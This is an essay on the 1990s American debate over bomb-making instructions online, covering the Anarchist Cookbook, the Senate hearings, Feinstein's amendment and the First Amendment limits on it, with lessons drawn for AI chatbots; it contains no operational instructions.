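# The 1990s debate over online bomb-making instructions and its lessons for AI

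## Bomb-making manuals before and on the early internet

In the second half of the 1990s, American politicians, police officers and journalists argued over whether the internet had made it possible for anyone to build a bomb. The argument intensified after April 19, 1995, when a truck bomb wrecked a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress responded in 1999 with a narrow law against teaching people to make bombs when the teacher wants the instruction used for a crime or knows that it will be. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived much the same worry. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language, can explain a great deal of chemistry, and some of their users mean harm. The 1990s debate is useful to study because almost three decades have passed since the law, so there is a record of what followed.

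### The printed literature

Bomb-making instructions are much older than the web. Anderson's *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America* (2016) starts with the bomb thrown during a labor rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886. At the trial, the judge admitted as evidence *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, an anarchist handbook that had supposedly guided the bombers. Anderson, a law professor, was introducing *The Wrong Hands* (2015), a history of such manuals by the English professor Ann Larabee, and describes the book's real subject as the long dispute over whether a free country may suppress them. At a 1995 Senate hearing, published guides to making bombs or committing violence were called "mayhem manuals."

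The most famous of these manuals is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which Lyle Stuart published in New York in 1971. Its author, William Powell, was 19 when he compiled it, and he opposed the Vietnam War and feared the draft. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *William Powell, author of counterculture manifesto ‘The Anarchist Cookbook’* (2017), he worked in the New York public library from declassified military documents, Army field guides, survivalist books and radical pamphlets. The book was therefore a compilation of material already on a library's shelves, to which Powell added the selection, the politics, the tone and some warnings. KAWC's *Documentarian Says Anarchist Cookbook Author Was Filled With Remorse* quotes one warning that almost all the recipes were dangerous, especially to a reader who played around without knowing what he was doing.

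Critics called the book reckless or pointless. The FBI decided that intervening would only increase interest in it. Activists close to militant groups thought Powell was profiting from the country's troubles, and someone threw stink bombs at his only press conference. Anderson credits the book with an important instructional role in bombings by the Weather Underground, a militant left-wing group, and others like it. That claim needs some caution, at least for the Weather Underground, because its members were already building bombs in 1970, before the book was on sale.

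Powell came to regret writing *The Anarchist Cookbook*. He became a Christian and a teacher, and in the late 1970s he asked the publisher, who held the copyright, to withdraw the book. The publisher refused. Powell later posted a note to buyers on Amazon calling it "a misguided product of my adolescent anger", while newspapers linked it to a series of atrocities. The Bangor Daily News' *William Powell, author who later renounced his notorious volume The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017) opens by quoting him: "I don't like to think that I contributed to people being killed." The Los Angeles Times puts the book's circulation at two million copies or more, "printed, downloaded or otherwise", but the figure is rough because nobody tracks all the downloads.

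Other publishers built businesses on the genre, and much of this "underground" literature was reprinted official writing. Peder Lund and Robert K. Brown founded the firm that became Paladin Press in 1970. In its first years they mostly reprinted government military manuals that private buyers could previously get only as stolen copies. Lund later added books on survivalism, martial arts, firearms and explosives.

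In 1996 Congress ordered a survey of how much bomb-making information was available, and the US Department of Justice (1997) formed a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). In what it called a cursory search of the Library of Congress, the committee found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making bombs and similar weapons, all of which any visitor could read or copy. The FBI's explosives unit had some 48 underground titles, all easy to buy. Mail-order catalogs and gun shows carried more.

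The committee also counted works outside the genre that it judged just as useful to a bomber, such as military training texts, a 1982 guide to explosives in road building from the Australian state road authorities, and a 1918 booklet on clearing farmland of rocks. It even included *Reader's Digest*, for a detailed account of a murder investigation. According to Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help*, Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* found that newspapers, textbooks and government guides almost always held the same information, usually in more accurate form. Yet congressional hearings and court cases mostly singled out the amateur manuals. Larabee attributes this to the manuals' "aura of deviance", which attracts both readers and prosecutors.

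The survey is good evidence of what a determined reader could obtain, but not of whether any of it worked. The Department expressly declined to vouch for the accuracy of the books it listed. A separate part of the study used case files to examine whether criminals had relied on these books.

### How the text moved online

Three kinds of online service mattered in this period. The oldest was the bulletin board system, a computer that other computers could call over the telephone. Kevin Driscoll's *A Prehistory of Social Media*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the first to two Chicago hobbyists in the winter of 1978. According to the Computer History Museum, millions of people used more than 100,000 boards over the 1980s and 1990s. Callers needed a personal computer and a modem to connect it to a telephone line. They could read and leave messages, and upload or download files. The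 owner of the machine that hosted the board decided what stayed on it. Many boards had a single phone line, so they served one caller at a time.

*American Civil Liberties Union v. Reno*, decided in June 1996 by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, contains an unusually reliable description of Usenet and the web, because both sides in the lawsuit had agreed to its account of the technology. The case concerned indecent material, but the technology was the same for bomb-making instructions. Usenet was a worldwide collection of more than 15,000 discussion groups, organized by subject. When someone posted a message to an ordinary group, their local computer automatically passed it to neighboring computers, which passed it on in turn, across roughly 200,000 machines. A few groups had a moderator who read messages first, but most did not. Users posted almost 100,000 messages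 a day. Each machine eventually deleted old messages to make room, but any reader could save a copy before then.

The World Wide Web was the newest of the three. The court described it as a series of documents stored on computers all over the internet, each with an address and many with links to other documents. Anyone could publish with a small computer costing under $1,500 or rented space on someone else's. A site's owner could require a password but usually did not. Search engines such as Yahoo, AltaVista and Lycos let a reader type a few words and get back a list of sites. The court found no central point from which anyone could block a site from the web.

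The internet changed how readers could get a book like Powell's. In 1975 a curious reader had to find a shop that stocked it or order it by mail, which meant giving a firm money, a name and an address. Borrowing left a trace too, and around 1970 federal agents were asking libraries who had taken out books the agents thought subversive. In 1996 the same reader could search from a college terminal or a public library, often at no charge, without knowing that a particular book existed or facing a shop assistant. He was probably less anonymous than he felt, since computers keep logs. The court estimated that up to 40 million people worldwide used the internet, under one percent of the world's population, but it expected 200 million by 1999.

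Copying mattered at least as much as price. In the early 1990s people typed or scanned large parts of the *Cookbook* into plain text files and put them on Usenet and university computers. Others renamed the files, added to them and passed them on, until much of what circulated under the title bore little relation to Powell's book. When Powell wanted the book withdrawn in the 1970s, he had only one publisher to ask, but twenty years later no one had the power to withdraw it.

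A member of the Justice Department's committee visited a single website and found a list of more than 110 bomb-making texts, each of which a visitor could open and print. The compiler had added a notice that he neither endorsed the procedures nor checked whether they were safe or valid. The Department added that a reader who didn't know the site's address could easily find such material with a search engine.

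On Usenet, the committee found users discussing bomb-making with each other. In August 1996 one user asked a newsgroup how to make a military explosive. A stranger posted an answer the next day, adding that it probably couldn't be done in a home kitchen. Another user complained that he had followed an earlier posting and "nearly blew my arms off!" Someone replied that he should stop sniveling. Officials who had been asked to show that the material was easy to find chose these anecdotes. Even so, the anecdotes suggest that finding instructions did not guarantee being able to use them successfully.

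### Oklahoma City and the first alarms

By the time of the Oklahoma City bombing, bomb-making manuals had existed for a century and had been appearing online for several years. The attack made them national news. Four days later, on April 23, 1995, the Los Angeles Times ran a story under a headline to the effect that there was no secret to making such a bomb: "Just Browse in a Bookstore, or Surf the Internet". Most of the material was still in bookstores rather than online.

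An often-repeated claim from the weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing is that instructions for a similar bomb were on the internet within hours of the explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, a legal briefing for members of Congress, states this as fact and adds that an "outpouring" of how-to manuals followed. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The Justice Department attributes the story to Robert Litt, one of its senior officials, who told it to a Senate hearing in May 1995 and was himself citing a news article. The claim may well be true, since given how Usenet worked, it would be surprising if nobody had posted something of the kind. But instructions posted after the explosion can't have helped the bombers, so the story is better evidence of how quickly such material could spread than of what it led to.

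The subject of the press coverage soon changed. The longer edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* cites a May 1995 U.S. News & World Report piece on hate and murder online. The 1996 and early 1997 stories it cites, from newspapers in St. Louis, Salt Lake City and Washington, are about teenagers, including a boy who lost fingers to a bomb that police said he had built from plans on the internet. From early on, the debate mixed fear of terrorists with fear of reckless children, though evidence about one often has little to do with the other.

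### Terms for the argument

The participants mostly lacked a shared vocabulary. Later writers have supplied one that helps clarify the disagreements in the debate.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or let someone cause it. His everyday example is a burglar who learns where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The definition does not cover a manual whose mistakes maim its reader, because Bostrom treats harm from false information as a separate problem.

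Bostrom also distinguishes the hazard in specific data, such as a blueprint, from what he calls an attention hazard, where the danger comes from pointing people toward something already public. Would-be attackers have many possible methods to search through, and publicity can shorten the search. Censorship can do the same, because people infer that a forbidden book must be worth reading. The FBI seems to have reasoned this way in 1971. But in 1997 the Justice Department's committee discussed whether printing titles and excerpts in a public report might help bombers, and concluded that it would create no additional risk because so much was already in circulation. This is a version of the availability argument, that it is pointless to restrict one source when the same information is available elsewhere.

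Two further terms make that argument testable. The *baseline* is what a person could do without a given source, and *uplift* is how much the source improves on that. For someone who wants to straighten a buckled bicycle wheel, the baseline might be what he could manage with a library book and a search engine, and the uplift is how much an evening class would add. The uplift may be large for a beginner but is about zero for a professional mechanic, so it depends on the learner as well as the class. The baseline also changes over time. In 1995 it was bookshops and libraries, and the internet was the new source to measure against them. For a chatbot, the baseline includes the whole web.

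*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing or from a teacher. A book on straightening a bicycle wheel may explain which way to turn the spokes, but the reader has to learn the right tension by feel. When a task requires a lot of tacit knowledge, more text provides less uplift than its length would suggest.

In sociology, a *moral panic* is a wave of public alarm that is out of proportion to the threat, usually aimed at a person or thing seen as a menace to society. For example, New York City banned pinball machines from 1942 to 1976, partly out of fear that they harmed young people. Calling something a moral panic requires some idea of how large the danger really was. Alarming headlines and the age of the bomb-making information aren't enough to show whether the alarm was out of proportion.

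### A stored document and a generated answer

Everyone who opened the same version of a web page in 1996 read the same words. A chatbot composes each reply using patterns it learned from enormous amounts of text, sometimes with the help of a web search, and may word the reply differently the next time. The user can also describe his own situation, ask what a sentence meant, or report that something went wrong and ask why. Usenet offered a crude version of this in the exchanges that the Justice Department found, but the question was public, the answer took a day, and it came from a stranger who might have known no chemistry. A chatbot replies privately and within seconds, though its fluent, confident answers can be wrong. Nobody could recall the text files of the 1990s once people had copied them, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can make it refuse, watch for suspicious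 requests and change its behavior overnight. The makers of open-weight models lack that control over copies that other people download, run and alter. They are in roughly the same position as Powell, who could not recall the copies already in circulation.

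## What Congress heard, proposed and enacted from 1995 to 1999

After the Oklahoma City bombing raised alarm about bomb-making instructions, Congress took four years to enact a law on them. The Senate held a hearing three weeks after the bombing, and the law was enacted in August 1999 as a short provision in a private relief bill, the kind of bill that benefits a named person or company. In between, the Senate approved the proposal four times without it becoming law, and its wording became much narrower.

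### The hearing of May 11, 1995

Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who was running for president, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on terrorism. Two days before the hearing, he told his colleagues that it would cover "the so-called mayhem manuals" (*Hearings Scheduled by the Subcommittee on Terrorism, Technology and Government Information*, Congressional Record, 1995). Other hearings in the series dealt with the administration's proposed terrorism laws, the concerns of constitutional rights groups, and the government's conduct in the deadly standoffs at Waco and Ruby Ridge. No senator had yet introduced a bill against bomb-making instructions online, so the witnesses were discussing the idea of a ban rather than a specific text. Boyles (1995), in *FARNET's Washington Update*, a newsletter for an association of computer networks, hoped that the hearing would simply let Congress vent.

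Speaking for the Justice Department, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Robert Litt warned that would-be terrorists and children could now get detailed bomb-making instructions, and he expected the problem to grow as more families went online. But he did not call for a ban. Existing law already let prosecutors charge anyone who planned a crime online, incited immediate violence or helped with a particular offense. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, Litt thought most people who posted instructions knew this, because they added the line "solely for informative purposes".

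The fullest account of what happened next is *Internet As Terrorist* (Meeks, 1995), a hostile dispatch that the journalist Brock Meeks emailed to his readers the same day. Meeks called the event a "hysteria-circus" and reported that Specter asked Litt whether he knew of any criminal act that had resulted from information on the internet. "No Senator, we do not," Litt answered. Specter asked twice more in other words, then told him to investigate and report back. Meeks concluded that no law enforcement agency had been able to link any crime to information on the internet. That goes further than Litt's answer, which was based on what his own department knew that day. Still, the senators who wrote a criminal law over the following month had no documented case from the Justice Department.

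Jerry Berman ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that defends civil liberties online. Berman (1995), in *Testimony of Jerry Berman*, agreed that bomb-making instructions were on the internet, and noted that the most detailed ones his group had found were on foreign sites. He argued that the Constitution protected merely publishing them, since readers scattered around the world were much less likely to act immediately than a crowd in front of a speaker. Surveillance worried him at least as much as a ban. He told the senators that FBI agents could read public discussion groups in some circumstances, but that the Bureau should not "train a large vacuum cleaner on the Internet" and collect citizens' political views.

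Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, had been a federal prosecutor in the 1970s, when he persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Another publication then printed the material anyway. He told the subcommittee that a ban on postings would be futile because terrorists could go to a library. He thought the law should deal with "information-plus", meaning information that somebody uses in a crime. William Burrington of America Online, a large commercial online service, said his company checked selected areas but could not watch every public message. He added that American law could do little about an international network.

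Rabbi Marvin Hier, founder of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which monitors hate groups, asked the government to investigate more of the threats and hate speech online. He also asked private networks to voluntarily ban hateful and violent messages.

Testimony about a ban was mixed, though accounts of the hearing can give the impression that every witness thought one unconstitutional. Berman thought so, at least for a ban on publication alone. Litt considered most postings protected but thought some could be prosecuted. Tuerkheimer and Burrington mainly objected that a ban would not work. Hier asked for stricter measures, but he wanted private companies to impose the ban, and the First Amendment restrains only the government. Nobody had yet drafted a law limited to people who wanted a crime to happen or knew that one was coming.

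Specter came close to that narrower question when he described a message from somebody online who wanted lessons in bomb-making in order to kill "evil Zionist people in the government". He asked whether the request was a crime, and Litt said it was not. Litt thought that answering it came close to a prosecutable offense and might already be one. Tuerkheimer disagreed, because the message was too general and named no target. Two experienced lawyers could not agree on whether existing law covered someone who gives instructions to a stranger with a declared wish to kill. For the next four years, this uncertainty was the strongest argument for a new law.

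Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, was impatient with the panel's free speech arguments. "You really have my dander up," she told the witnesses, adding that this was not what the country was about. Berman replied that it was exactly that. A subcommittee staffer told Meeks that when Feinstein was mayor of San Francisco, someone had sent her office a letter bomb, which failed. Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, wanted online services to tell parents when a child opened an account and let them block parts of the network, and he warned the industry that Congress would act if it didn't. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, thought the law should punish dangerous conduct and leave speech alone. He thought banning material online would do little for safety when anyone could read it on paper.

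### Approved by the Senate, dropped in conference

Feinstein had a proposal ready within a month. Her first draft would have punished anyone who distributed information they had reason to know could be used to make a bomb, according to the Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995). Don Haines, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said it would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb.

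The amendment Feinstein brought to the Senate floor on June 5, 1995 was already narrower. It required the distributor to intend, or to know, that the information would "likely be used" for a crime. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, was concerned about explosives companies that legitimately train people. He worked on the wording with Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, and the version the Senate accepted omitted the word "likely". The Senate added it to its antiterrorism bill, S. 735, without a recorded vote. Haines preferred the new text but still thought it attacked speech instead of action. He also thought it unnecessary, because conspiracy law already covered people who helped with a crime.

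In April 1996, the conference committee of House and Senate members negotiating a final version of the antiterrorism bill removed the Feinstein amendment. In its place, the committee ordered the Justice Department's study of bomb-making information, which also had to consider whether a new law was necessary and constitutional.

It isn't clear who was responsible. In the Congressional Record (1996) for April 16, Feinstein supposed that the conferees had acted at the request of the National Rifle Association (NRA), but she gave no evidence and admitted that she could not work out why it would care. The NRA was fighting another of her proposals in the same bill, for tracer particles in explosives, which perhaps made it an obvious suspect. Hatch, who had taken part in the negotiations, described opponents on the far left and far right of the House and mentioned concerns about free speech and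 intellectual property.

The next day Biden moved to send the bill back to the conference committee with orders to restore the ban. In the debate (Congressional Record 1996, April 17), Hatch argued that existing law already covered anyone who trained a terrorist as part of a conspiracy. Biden answered that conspiracy requires an agreement. He gave the example of a stranger who asks how to make a bomb and a teacher who explains it without asking questions. They have agreed on nothing, so there is no conspiracy, even if the teacher can see what the stranger intends.

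Biden was right that this was a gap, but his amendment did not cover some of his own examples. He wanted to jail the person who teaches a 14-year-old to make a bomb without wondering why the boy is asking. Such a teacher is reckless, but the amendment applied only to teachers who knew about the intended crime or wanted it to happen. Biden also complained that nobody had demanded a study before acting against pornography on the internet. The complaint was fair, since Congress had banned indecent material online only two months earlier.

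Hatch objected mainly on grounds of timing. He said that he did not entirely disagree with Biden, but that any return to conference would kill the bill, and the anniversary of the bombing was that Friday. The Senate voted 51 to 48 to set Biden's motion aside. Every Republican present except Specter voted with Hatch, and every Democrat voted with Biden, including Leahy, who had warned against censorship at the hearing. This split is better evidence of party discipline on a large bill than of what senators thought about free speech. The House approved the bill the next day by 293 to 133, according to *104th Congress > House > Vote 992*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

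### Newspapers, senators and the police

Feinstein had promised to try again on another bill, and she chose the defense authorization, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. On June 27, 1996, as she was preparing the amendment, the Los Angeles Times ran a story headlined "Internet Cited for Surge in Bomb Reports". She had it reprinted the next day in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996) as proof that the need for her law was growing.

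The story's numbers are less clear than its headline. Calls about suspected bombs rose by more than 35 percent in 1995 at both the city police and the county sheriff's department, but police officials attributed part of the increase to public nervousness after Oklahoma City and other attacks. The police found 41 real explosives that year, more than double the number in 1992. The sheriff's department found 69, 50 percent more than in 1994 but only about 10 percent more than in 1992, so its count must have fallen between 1992 and 1994. A sheriff's lieutenant said that "a lot of" the cases involved kids who had found instructions on the internet, but the story gives no count. In one case that week, police found a printed manual.

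Many of the other stories supporters quoted were about teenagers. In early 1996 police near Syracuse, New York, charged three 13-year-olds with plotting to bomb their junior high school using plans from the internet. The boys had already set off a test device in a field, starting a small fire. Four teenagers in Mission Viejo, California, told investigators they had learned bomb-making from friends who got the method online. Feinstein repeatedly showed the Senate a newspaper cartoon of a mother boasting on the telephone about how much her son was learning on the internet, while the boy sat at his computer attaching a timer to dynamite.

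There is no reason to doubt that boys like these had looked at such material, but nearly all the stories relied on what a police officer or a young suspect said about where the idea came from. None compared the boys with earlier ones who had used a book or a friend's advice. The newspapers quoted the police, the senators quoted the newspapers, and the press then reported on the senators. Feinstein sometimes added claims of her own. In 1997 she cited a federal count of young people killed and injured while making explosives between 1992 and 1995 and told the Senate that most of this came "right off of the Internet". She gave no source for that claim, and few teenagers had internet access in 1992. In the same speech she said that 86 explosives were found in Los Angeles County in 1995, although the two agencies' figures in the newspaper add up to 110. The counts may have covered different places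 or devices.

Quotations also changed as people repeated them. Meeks wrote that the *subtext* of the May 1995 hearing was that the internet had become a "clear and present danger". A day later, Boyles reported that Specter had called it one. Boyles's newsletter shares other details with Meeks's dispatch, so the statement attributed to the senator was probably a critic's summary.

The supporters had better arguments than these examples suggest. One was the gap in conspiracy law. Another concerned the purpose of the manuals. When opponents pointed out that an encyclopedia also explains explosives, Feinstein replied that she had read the encyclopedia article and it did not tell anyone how to hide a bomb inside a household object. Farmers clearing tree stumps and mining companies have no use for such a device. She thought that someone who published instructions for one, with advice on stealing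 the chemicals, had made his purpose plain. Supporters also argued that a computer could send the instructions to many people within minutes. Biden added that the requirement of intent or knowledge was a high standard, and he insisted that he took "a back seat to no one" in defending free speech.

Feinstein's argument about purpose is serious, because a jury may infer a writer's intent from the text. But her amendment did not ban any text for its content, and a prosecutor would still have had to prove what the distributor intended or knew. Someone who had posted a file publicly would rarely have known what particular readers, such as three boys near Syracuse, were planning.

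The Senate accepted the amendment on June 28, 1996, again without a recorded vote. By the end of July the conferees on the defense bill had removed it.

### The Justice Department's study and a new draft

On April 29, 1997, the Justice Department published the study Congress had ordered. The department's lawyers agreed with Senators Feinstein and Biden that no existing federal law gave a satisfactory basis for prosecution in certain kinds of cases the two had identified. They thought Feinstein's proposal would be constitutional in most if not all of its applications with modest changes, and they supplied a redraft.

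Declan McCullagh (1997), a Washington correspondent for Time Inc.'s online Netly News, opened *Bombs Away* with the line "Internet fear-mongering is back in vogue inside the White House" and described the administration as "proposing a new law to restrict such information". He had a point about the tone of the debate, but he left out that the Department wanted to punish only people who spread instructions in order to help a crime, or who knew that a particular recipient was planning one. The Department also warned that the First Amendment would not allow an indiscriminate ban. Congress had ordered the study, which found much the same material in libraries and bookshops, though McCullagh presented it as an assault on the internet.

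Feinstein and Biden offered the redraft on June 19, 1997 as an amendment to the next defense bill. This time the Senate held a recorded vote, and the amendment passed 94 to 0, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). Fourteen months earlier, the Senate had split along party lines over the ban. The Department's approval probably helped, as did the fact that no larger bill was at risk that week. In October the conferees took the amendment out again. Strom Thurmond, who managed the defense bill, had called it worthy but "primarily a judicial amendment", and its weak connection to military matters probably hurt it in those negotiations.

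The Congressional Research Service gives the number H.R. 1211 to both the 1997 defense bill and a private bill for the relief of the Kerr-McGee Corporation. The number is correct only for the Kerr-McGee bill. The defense bill was H.R. 1119 in the House and S. 936 in the Senate.

### From Columbine to Kerr-McGee

The Kerr-McGee bill proved to be the important one. After the House passed it, the Senate Judiciary Committee apparently added the Feinstein amendment in 1998, but the full Senate never took up the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendment returned in a new Kerr-McGee bill, S. 606, on March 15, 1999.

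Five weeks later two students at Columbine High School in Littleton, Colorado, murdered twelve students and a teacher. They had also brought homemade bombs, and press reports linked the attack to instructions on the internet. In May the Senate added the ban to a juvenile crime bill. Hatch, who had led the opposition to Biden's motion in 1996, was now Feinstein's co-sponsor. The Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* quoted Feinstein on "a steady stream of incidents" involving young people since the massacre. It also reported skeptics' view that intent would be hard to prove and that most bomb-making material online would remain protected speech. The newspaper called the measure's prospects "dim" because conference committees had already killed it three times.

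The newspaper was right about the juvenile crime bill, which never became law. But the Senate passed the Kerr-McGee bill on July 1 and the House followed on August 2, both with little comment. In the House, Bill McCollum, a Florida Republican, said the internet had made it all too easy to send bomb-making information to anyone with a personal computer. President Clinton signed the bill later that month as Public Law 106-54, and the ban became Section 842(p).

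The ban in Section 842(p) was already in the Kerr-McGee bill before the Columbine massacre, and the redraft had won a unanimous vote two years earlier. The massacre may well have made members less willing to object, but the main change in 1999 was which bill carried the ban.

### How the wording narrowed

The successive texts differ in what a distributor had to intend or know, and in the kind of crime that had to be involved.

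| Version | State of mind required | Crime required |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 1995 | Reason to know that the information could be used to make a bomb | None |
| Offered June 5, 1995 | Intends, or knows that the information "will likely be used" | Any federal offense, or a criminal purpose affecting interstate commerce |
| Approved June 1995 and June 1996 | Intends, or knows that the information "will be used" | The same |
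| Approved June 1997 | Intends a criminal use, or knows that a particular recipient intends one | Any federal offense, or a state or local offense affecting interstate commerce |
| Enacted 1999 | Intends a criminal use, or knows that a particular recipient intends one | A federal crime of violence |

The first draft could have covered chemistry teachers and reporters, since they have reason to know that an accurate account of an explosive might help someone make a bomb. The version of June 5, 1995 protected most of them by requiring a connection to a crime, but the word "likely" left a problem for anyone with a large audience. A publisher who sells ten thousand copies of a manual can be fairly sure that at least one buyer is likely to misuse it. Removing "likely" raised the standard but didn't fully solve the problem, because a prosecutor could still argue that the publisher knew some buyer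 would misuse the manual.

The 1997 redraft dealt with publishers by splitting the offense in two. The intent requirement covers a distributor who wants the information used for a crime, even if he doesn't know who will use it, so posting it on a website open to everybody can qualify. The knowledge requirement covers someone who knows that the particular person he is teaching intends to commit a crime, even if he doesn't want it to happen. This second part fits Biden's teacher, who doesn't care what happens as long as he isn't asked to take part. A publisher who only suspects that some of his readers are criminals falls under neither part.

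Congress narrowed the proposal for the last time in 1999. The Department's redraft had covered any federal offense and many state ones, including breaches of explosives-handling rules that threatened nobody. The final law requires a federal crime of violence, which broadly means either an offense that involves force or the threat of it against people or property, or a felony that by its nature carries a substantial risk of such force. The maximum sentence stayed at 20 years throughout.

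The law became broader in one respect. The 1995 text dealt only with making explosives. From 1997 the ban also covered instructions for using them, and it extended to "weapons of mass destruction", a category that includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

Even Feinstein, the sponsor, sometimes confused the two parts of the offense. Before the 1997 vote, Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, asked her whether her amendment would apply to opponents of fur farming who had posted instructions online for bombing mink farms, with a reminder to check that no animal or human was inside. According to the Congressional Record, she answered that it would if the person who posted them knew of a criminal purpose, "which this would be". But under the text before the Senate, knowledge counted only if it concerned a particular recipient, and a public web page has none. A prosecutor would have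 had to prove that the activists wanted readers to blow up farms, which might not have been difficult since their page was written for that purpose. Intent would have been much harder to prove against someone who posted the same instructions without mentioning mink, which could have fallen under what Litt had described to the subcommittee in 1995 as "solely for informative purposes."

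## What free speech law allowed and whom the law was used against

Feinstein's answer about the mink farms conflated intent and knowledge, which the Justice Department's lawyers had carefully separated in their 1997 study. They based the distinction on the Supreme Court's free speech cases, which also ruled out a simple ban on the instructions.

### Why Congress could not ban the text

Bomb manuals often include calls for violence, and the US Department of Justice considered these first. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally, the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he means to bring about imminent lawless action and his words are likely to do so. The Court applied this test strictly in 1973, when it threw out the conviction of an anti-war protester who had shouted that the crowd would take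 the street later, because "later" was no definite time and he had addressed nobody in particular. Since years may pass before anyone acts on a manual, the Department doubted that the government could ever punish someone for publishing a text that advocates crime.

The senators worried more about the instructions than the slogans. In analyzing the instructions, the Department relied on *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court overturned damages against a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name from a police report. Under that ruling, the government may punish a publisher for printing true, lawfully obtained information only to serve an interest "of the highest order", and only under a narrowly drawn rule. The Department assumed that keeping bomb-making instructions from violent criminals was important enough, but a ban would have trouble meeting the second requirement.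 In the Florida case, the Court had objected that the state would punish a newspaper even if the whole community already knew the name. Congress did not intend to ban encyclopedias, government blasting manuals or the lessons that explosives companies give their customers, so a ban on underground manuals would punish some publishers without making the information unavailable.

This is the legal version of the availability argument, and it is cruder than the practical version. A court needs to know only whether the information is public elsewhere, not how easily an angry 15-year-old could find or follow the other copy.

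Congress also could not punish publishers merely because they should have foreseen that some reader would come to harm or do harm. The Department listed several lawsuits on this point, all of which the publisher or broadcaster had won. In one, a child was injured while copying a sound effect from the *Mickey Mouse Club*. In another, a viewer died trying a hanging stunt he saw on the *Tonight Show*. In a third, mushroom hunters fell ill after eating species that their guidebook described as safe. With an audience of thousands, some misuse is nearly always foreseeable, so a publisher who was liable for it could protect himself only by not publishing.

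The government had more success in 1979 with a text that was not yet public. It persuaded a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, and the order lasted a few months. Tuerkheimer, the law professor who testified to Specter's subcommittee in 1995, had won the case as a prosecutor. An order that stops publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts treat it with more suspicion than punishment afterwards. The article's author had not seen any classified documents, but the Atomic Energy Act restricted information about nuclear weapon design, and the judge thought this could include a design that a private citizen had worked out for himself.

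The judge ruled as he did because he found that no correct description of this type of weapon was public. When the magazine asked him to reconsider, arguing that the key ideas were already public, he disagreed. While the magazine's appeal was pending, other publications printed the substance of the article. The government then asked the appeals court to dismiss the case, *The Progressive* ran its article, and nobody was prosecuted. As a result, no higher court ever decided whether the order had been lawful. Even to get that order, the government needed a case about a hydrogen bomb, a special statute and a judge convinced that the information was not public. Bomb manuals were public, since any visitor to the Library of Congress could ask to read them.

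### When words are part of a crime

The law treats words differently when someone uses them to help commit a crime. A lookout at a burglary can be an accomplice even if all he does is speak. The US Department of Justice gave the example of an architecture professor, who may show his students the blueprint of a bank but becomes an accomplice if he gives it to robbers so that they can rob the bank. He would have no defense even if the blueprint was publicly available and he had copied it from a textbook or got it at city hall.

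Federal courts had repeatedly upheld convictions of people who taught others to cheat on their taxes, and the lack of imminence was no defense. Someone who teaches the method in October is still guilty when a student files a false return in April. *Brandenburg* protects advocacy of lawbreaking because it is often tied to politics and the danger it poses is usually remote. Neither reason applies to explaining which false figures to enter on a tax return.

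Neither of the two obstacles to a ban, the delay before anyone acts and the existence of other copies, applies once a distributor is helping with a crime. The remaining question was when handing out information counts as helping. The easiest case was a teacher who wants particular pupils to use the lesson for violence. In 1968 Congress had made it a crime to teach people to make or use explosives for a riot or other "civil disorder", even if the teacher only had "reason to know" of that purpose. Two appeals courts had avoided constitutional problems by reading the law more narrowly. One of them, in 1972, required proof that the teacher intended the unlawful use or knew of it. Feinstein's first draft in 1995 used the same "reason to know" phrase that had troubled those courts.

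The case of a publisher who hopes that some unknown reader will commit a crime was harder, because he and the reader are not acting together in any ordinary sense. The Department also conceded that his book might be no more dangerous than the same book from a publisher with innocent motives. This concession is awkward for anyone who sees such a law as a way to control an information hazard, because the hazard comes from the text and its readers. Under the intent requirement, punishment depends on the publisher's blame, so two people can upload identical files that do the same damage and only the one who intended to help a crime goes to prison.

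The Department relied mainly on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court refused to protect a former CIA officer who exposed American agents with the declared purpose of obstructing intelligence work. But the agents' names were secret, and the Court had not decided whether a bad purpose would be enough by itself to remove protection. The Department thought it should be, provided the prosecution could prove the purpose beyond reasonable doubt. Proof that misuse was a natural consequence of publication would not be enough. A jury could consider the statements in the manual, whether the seller had advertised to criminals, and whether the instructions had any lawful use.

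The other half of the law concerns a distributor who doesn't want a crime but knows that his customer does. Here Feinstein's original wording was too weak as well as too broad. It required the distributor to know that the information "will be used" for a crime, and courts usually take knowledge of a future event to mean near certainty. A man who sold a manual to someone with a declared plan could truthfully say he had doubted the customer would go through with it. The Department's redraft instead required the distributor to know the customer's present intention, and the Department believed that awareness of a high probability would be enough to meet that requirement.

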